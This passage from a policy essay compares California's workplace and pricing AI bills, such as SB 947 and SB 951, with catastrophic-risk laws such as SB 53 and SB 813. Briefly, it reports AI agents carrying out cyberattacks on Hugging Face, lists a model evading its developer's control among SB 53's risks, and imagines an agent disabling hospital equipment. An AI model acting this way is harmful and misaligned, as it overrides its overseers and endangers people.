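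Unions had meanwhile publicly pressured Newsom. In February 2026 Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the national union federation, spoke in Sacramento about AI's effect on labor. Charlie Wishman, head of the Iowa federation, warned that Newsom would face questions about it before Iowa's presidential caucuses, as Redwood City Pulse (2026) reported. The governor's spokesperson replied that no governor had done more to protect workers from AI "without killing jobs or innovation", according to The Mendocino Voice's *Union leaders have a message for Newsom* (2026). The pressure may have helped SB 947, but the cuts to the bill also removed much of what Newsom had objected to.

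### The employers' objections

Employers mostly accepted the idea of a human check. Ashley Hoffman of the California Chamber of Commerce told the Senate labor committee that "there should be a human in the loop", and that the dispute was over when and how.

In her main example, software repeatedly reports that a forklift driver is going too fast. The driver is careful while a manager watches, but the alerts resume once the manager leaves. Hoffman said that under the bill as it stood in April, the employer could not discipline the driver because nobody had corroborated the alerts. This was a good objection, and the signed law meets it by letting the manager rely on the recorded speeds. But the same wording lets Luis's manager rely on the time log. A rule that accepts the system's own data will catch a program that misreads its data, but it will often miss one whose data are wrong or leave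 out the reason for what happened.

Employers also complained that the bill was too broad. The April version applied even when an ADS only assisted with a decision, so a tool that contributed 1 percent would have triggered the same investigation as one that contributed 99 percent. Within weeks, the Senate narrowed this to decisions that relied primarily on an ADS. The Chamber also objected to the ban on prediction, pointing out that banks use software to assess fraud risk and that a ban could stop them from catching dishonest employees. That was a reason to make an exception for fraud, but the Assembly dropped the whole ban. The committee had gathered good evidence for some limit on prediction. In one test, the journalist Hilke Schellmann got consistently high scores from a hiring program while reading aloud an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German.

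Public employers as well as businesses objected to the cost. Cities and counties called the bill an unfunded mandate and said nobody had given them specific examples of misuse by local governments. The Chamber's coalition predicted costly lawsuits "for even the smallest of employers", though that argument was much weaker once workers could no longer sue.

Finally, opponents said that SB 947 duplicated existing rules. Uber and Lyft argued that other laws already covered the removal of drivers from their apps, and the Assembly settled that objection by taking contractors out of the bill. Senate committee staff asked McNerney what gaps the bill would fill in the new privacy rules, which they said help workers understand how automated systems use their data. SB 947 adds that a person must corroborate the result before the employer acts on it. The notices overlap more, so an employer that gives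 the SB 947 notice can skip similar ones under most other state laws. The FEHA rules overlap less with the bill, since Luis may have no discrimination claim.

The unions replied that employers were already handing decisions to machines. They cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a résumé website, in which 60 percent of managers said they used AI for important decisions about workers, and a fifth of those said they let it make final decisions without human input. The figures are self-reported and cover AI in general, so they are weak evidence of how often a California employer fires someone based solely on a program's output.

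Senator Dave Cortese made a better argument at the April hearing, which does not depend on how common the practice is. He argued that a human reviewer, unlike a machine, can testify under oath about why a worker lost a job. On this view, having a reviewer makes the employer answerable for the decision, even if human judgment is no more accurate than the software's.

### SB 951 and layoffs

None of this would protect Luis if the warehouse replaced him with a robot. SB 951 would have slowed such a layoff but not prevented it. Under the May 14 version, described in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 951* (2026), employers would have to give 60 days' written notice before AI or other automation displaced 25 or more workers within 30 days. They would have to identify the jobs and the type of system, and explain why they were using it. At employers with more than 100 workers, those losing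 their jobs would get the first bid on other positions. An employer that gave no notice could owe each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits.

California already requires 60 days' notice of layoffs of 50 or more people at employers with at least 75, so for large layoffs the main change would have been requiring employers to say when automation was the cause. Employers would also have had to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for a job because of automation. Reyes argued that policymakers lacked reliable data on the effects of AI, and the state would have published the notices and a quarterly summary.

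The data would probably have been incomplete, because the bill covered only layoffs caused "in whole" by automation. A company that blamed both AI and weak sales could have argued that it owed no notice. The legislature passed SB 951 as well as SB 947, according to the California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills*, but no record of the governor's decision on SB 951 has been found.

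## How this differs from laws on catastrophic AI risk

Software has helped businesses make ordinary decisions, such as raising a rent or hastily dismissing a worker. While Wahab was in the state Senate, the legislature also passed three bills about much larger dangers. These bills reflect the catastrophic-risk framing, which treats AI chiefly as a possible cause of mass casualties, very large damage or loss of human control. No statement by Wahab comparing this framing with her own approach has been found, so the comparison here is based on the bills themselves.

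### SB 1047, SB 53 and SB 813

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 1047 (2024) for the largest AI models, which cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, test each model before release, be able to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill aimed to prevent events such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them for sensitive decisions.

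Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. It applies to developers of "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

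SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
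- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A loss can therefore exceed SB 53's threshold without counting as a catastrophic risk. If shared pricing software raised the rent of 500,000 tenants by $200 a month, they would pay an extra $1.2 billion in a year. That is above the threshold, but the law would not count it because recommending a rent is not on the list and the loss builds up over many leases.

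McNerney, who also wrote SB 947, wrote the third bill, SB 813, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent third parties to assess the "potential safety risks" of AI systems, according to McNerney's summary of the year, *2026 Legislative and Budget Packages* (California State Senate, 2026). Under SB 53, a developer can comply by writing an undemanding plan and following it, a weakness that outside assessment could make up for. "Safety risks" is broader than "catastrophic risk", so SB 813 fits the catastrophic-risk framing more loosely than Wiener's bills do.

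### Where the two kinds of law differ

| | Pricing and workplace bills | Catastrophic-risk bills |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Unfair or collusive prices, unjustified dismissals, loss of work | Mass casualties, very large damage, loss of control |
| Who suffers it | Shoppers, tenants and workers | Potentially anyone, including people who never dealt with the system |
| Already happening? | Yes, but nobody knows how often | Not on the scale SB 53 describes, though smaller incidents have occurred |
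| Whom the law binds | Mostly the business using the software | The model's developer |
| Remedy | Bans, notices, human review, penalties and sometimes refunds | Safety plans, outside assessment, incident reports and penalties |

The two kinds of law bind different parties largely because the harms differ. A warehouse decides how to use its time-tracking software, so a law against careless dismissals has to bind the warehouse. Someone who wants a model's help with a biological weapon will ignore any law on how to use the model, so it is more useful to regulate the developer.

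A law on catastrophic risk also has to work before the harm occurs, because no later remedy can help people who die in an epidemic. A worker who loses a job by mistake, by contrast, can at least in principle get it back or receive compensation.

AB 325 is an exception to this division because it binds companies that distribute a pricing algorithm as well as those that use it. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *2025 Legislative Bill Summary* (2025) describes two other bills that reach both groups. AB 1018 would have required developers and users of ADS to be open about systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. AB 316, which became law, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in a civil suit that the AI acted autonomously. That rule could help the victim of a rogue AI agent as much as a tenant or a worker.

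The evidence for Wahab's low-battery example is thin, and concern about catastrophic risk now has some basis in events, so it is also too simple to call one set of harms proven and the other hypothetical. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) quotes ten members of Congress who called recent incidents "warning shots", which implies that the catastrophe itself has not happened.

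### Do the two kinds of law compete?

Some critics of SB 1047 thought it drew effort away from harms people were already suffering. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, argued that the bill focused too much on catastrophic risks. Khari Johnson, a technology reporter at CalMatters, agreed with Hanna when discussing the criticism with Hendrix (2024) in *What's Going On In California?*. Johnson thought it was telling that AB 2930, a bill against discrimination by AI, failed in the same session. Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, told Johnson that protecting people from discriminatory AI ought to be easier to agree on.

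This criticism holds only if attention is scarce and legislators would otherwise have given it to present harms. Publicity clearly was scarce, and Hendrix said SB 1047 had received "most of the oxygen". But the legislature passed roughly 20 AI bills that year, on subjects from deepfakes to the protection of children, so it had time for other AI issues. Johnson also recalled that 2024 was the second year the discrimination bill had been proposed, so it had already failed once before SB 1047 existed.

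Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar-sounding complaint that the bill focused on scenarios from a few extreme think tanks. He was dismissing the danger, whereas Hanna wanted lawmakers to deal with other dangers first. But a company can use Hanna's argument to help defeat a safety bill and then oppose the discrimination bill as well. Politicians who make the argument may not support regulating the other dangers either. Newsom faulted SB 1047 for ignoring how businesses use AI, and a year later he vetoed SB 7, which would have regulated that use.

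A good argument in the other direction is that laws on present harms leave severe risks unaddressed. For example, an AI agent might break into a hospital's network and disable its equipment. Even perfect enforcement of Unruh, FEHA and SB 947 would do nothing to prevent this, because the agent would not have set a price, dismissed a worker, or treated anyone worse because of a protected characteristic.

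In their letter of September 16, 2026, the ten members of Congress urged House leaders to advance AI legislation "before true catastrophes occur", especially in critical infrastructure and the financial system. Two months earlier, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to disclose risks, undergo independent safety reviews and report dangerous incidents. These risks do not justify neglecting discrimination, and the letter does not suggest that they do.

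California's record gives limited support to the idea that the two kinds of bills compete. In 2024, SB 1047 and AB 2930 both failed. The 2025 session fits Hanna's concern better, since SB 53 became law while SB 7, AB 1018 and both of Wahab's pricing bills did not. But AB 325, which is probably why SB 384 stopped, also became law that year. Newsom's stated objections to SB 7 concerned its effects on businesses. In September 2026 he signed both SB 813 and the pared-down SB 947 within three weeks. Business opposition looks like a bigger obstacle to the workplace bills than enthusiasm for safety laws, although competition for staff time or political favors would be hard to detect from outside.

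Some legislators have supported both causes. McNerney wrote a law of each kind in the same year. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, signed the letter on severe risks and cosponsors the federal AI Civil Rights Act. Wahab voted for SB 7 and SB 947 in the same two years that the legislature passed SB 53 and SB 813, and nothing in these bills prevented a senator from supporting all four.

Johnson found that people worried about catastrophe and people worried about discrimination both valued SB 1047's testing before release and its protection for whistleblowers. Gerard de Graaf, who headed the European Union's office in San Francisco, saw the California bills as complementary and told Johnson that SB 1047, AB 2930 and AB 3211, a bill on watermarks for AI-made images, would together cover most of the EU's AI Act.

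### The federal AI Civil Rights Act

The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act is the closest federal counterpart to the civil-rights side of Wahab's work. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York led its reintroduction on December 2, 2025, after a 2024 version died in committee. It would ban algorithms that discriminate by traits such as race, gender or disability in decisions about jobs, housing, education, healthcare and credit. Government Executive's *Democrats bring back AI civil rights bill* reports that developers would have to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, including assessments before release and independent audits. The bill would also let people choose a human decision-maker over an algorithm.

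The Federal Trade Commission would oversee the law. Individuals and states could also enforce it, according to *AI Civil Rights Act*, a summary by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the bill's main advocates. That would go further than SB 947, which does not let workers sue. To argue that the law is needed, the committee says mortgage algorithms have rejected Black applicants up to 80 percent more often than white applicants with similar profiles, but it gives no source for the figure.

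Labor groups support the bill as well. *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2025) quotes Jody Calemine of the AFL-CIO as saying that employers increasingly use AI to "hire, fire, surveil, and make disciplinary decisions". The Teamsters and the United Steelworkers also endorsed the bill.

In a case like Amazon's hiring software, the Act would go further than FEHA by requiring someone to check for bias before an employer used the software on applicants. The Act's ban on discrimination would not help Luis if the warehouse's program treated everyone equally harshly, though the option of a human decision might. The ban also would not cover a surcharge for a low battery or two landlords who charge the same inflated rent. Its focus on discrimination makes the Act more like SB 403, Wahab's caste bill, than her bills on prices. But the Act's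 audits and the duties it places on developers resemble the tools of SB 1047 and SB 813.

On September 3, 2026, LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) listed 30 House sponsors for the bill, all Democrats, and Wahab was not among them. She had taken office the day before, so her absence doesn't indicate whether she supports the bill. No later record of her joining has been found. LegiScan also shows that the bill had not moved since its referral to committee and that its Senate companion, with five Democratic sponsors, was still in committee. Both will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027, and supporters would have to reintroduce the Act.

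### Federal override and Wahab's record in the House

Markey and his colleagues reintroduced the bill partly because of a campaign in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The House passed such a moratorium in May 2025, and the Senate removed it in July by a vote of 99 to 1. Markey said in December that technology companies were lobbying to add it to the annual defense bill. Later that month, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

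Supporters of a federal override want companies to face one national standard instead of fifty. But Congress may remove the state rules without agreeing on any of its own. California legislators had already used congressional inaction to justify SB 1047. Johnson pointed out that California passed a privacy law in 2018 and Congress had still not passed a comparable one six years later.

The version of the moratorium that the House passed covered both AI models and automated decision systems, so it would have threatened safety laws like SB 53 as well as workplace laws like SB 947. It made an exception for laws that apply equally to AI and everything else. Unruh and FEHA would probably have survived under that exception, because they forbid discrimination whether a person or a program carries it out. California workers could still have challenged a biased algorithm, but they might have lost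 the right to have a person check an algorithm's decisions when there was no bias.

Wahab has almost no record on these questions in Congress so far. Her official profile from the Clerk of the House, *Aisha Wahab*, listed no committee assignments in early September 2026. No later assignment has been found, nor any AI bill she cosponsored or statement on AI she made as a House member. She did not sign the September 16 letter, but she had been in office for only two weeks, and its signers already led the House's work on AI.

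Her first House speech, printed in the Congressional Record's *Swearing In of the Honorable Aisha Wahab* (2026), did not mention AI. She spoke about the cost of housing, groceries and healthcare, and about people who feel "overlooked by those in power". She also said the Americans she had met believe dignity belongs to everyone, "regardless of faith, gender, education, income, background, or circumstance". Unruh protects faith and gender but not income.
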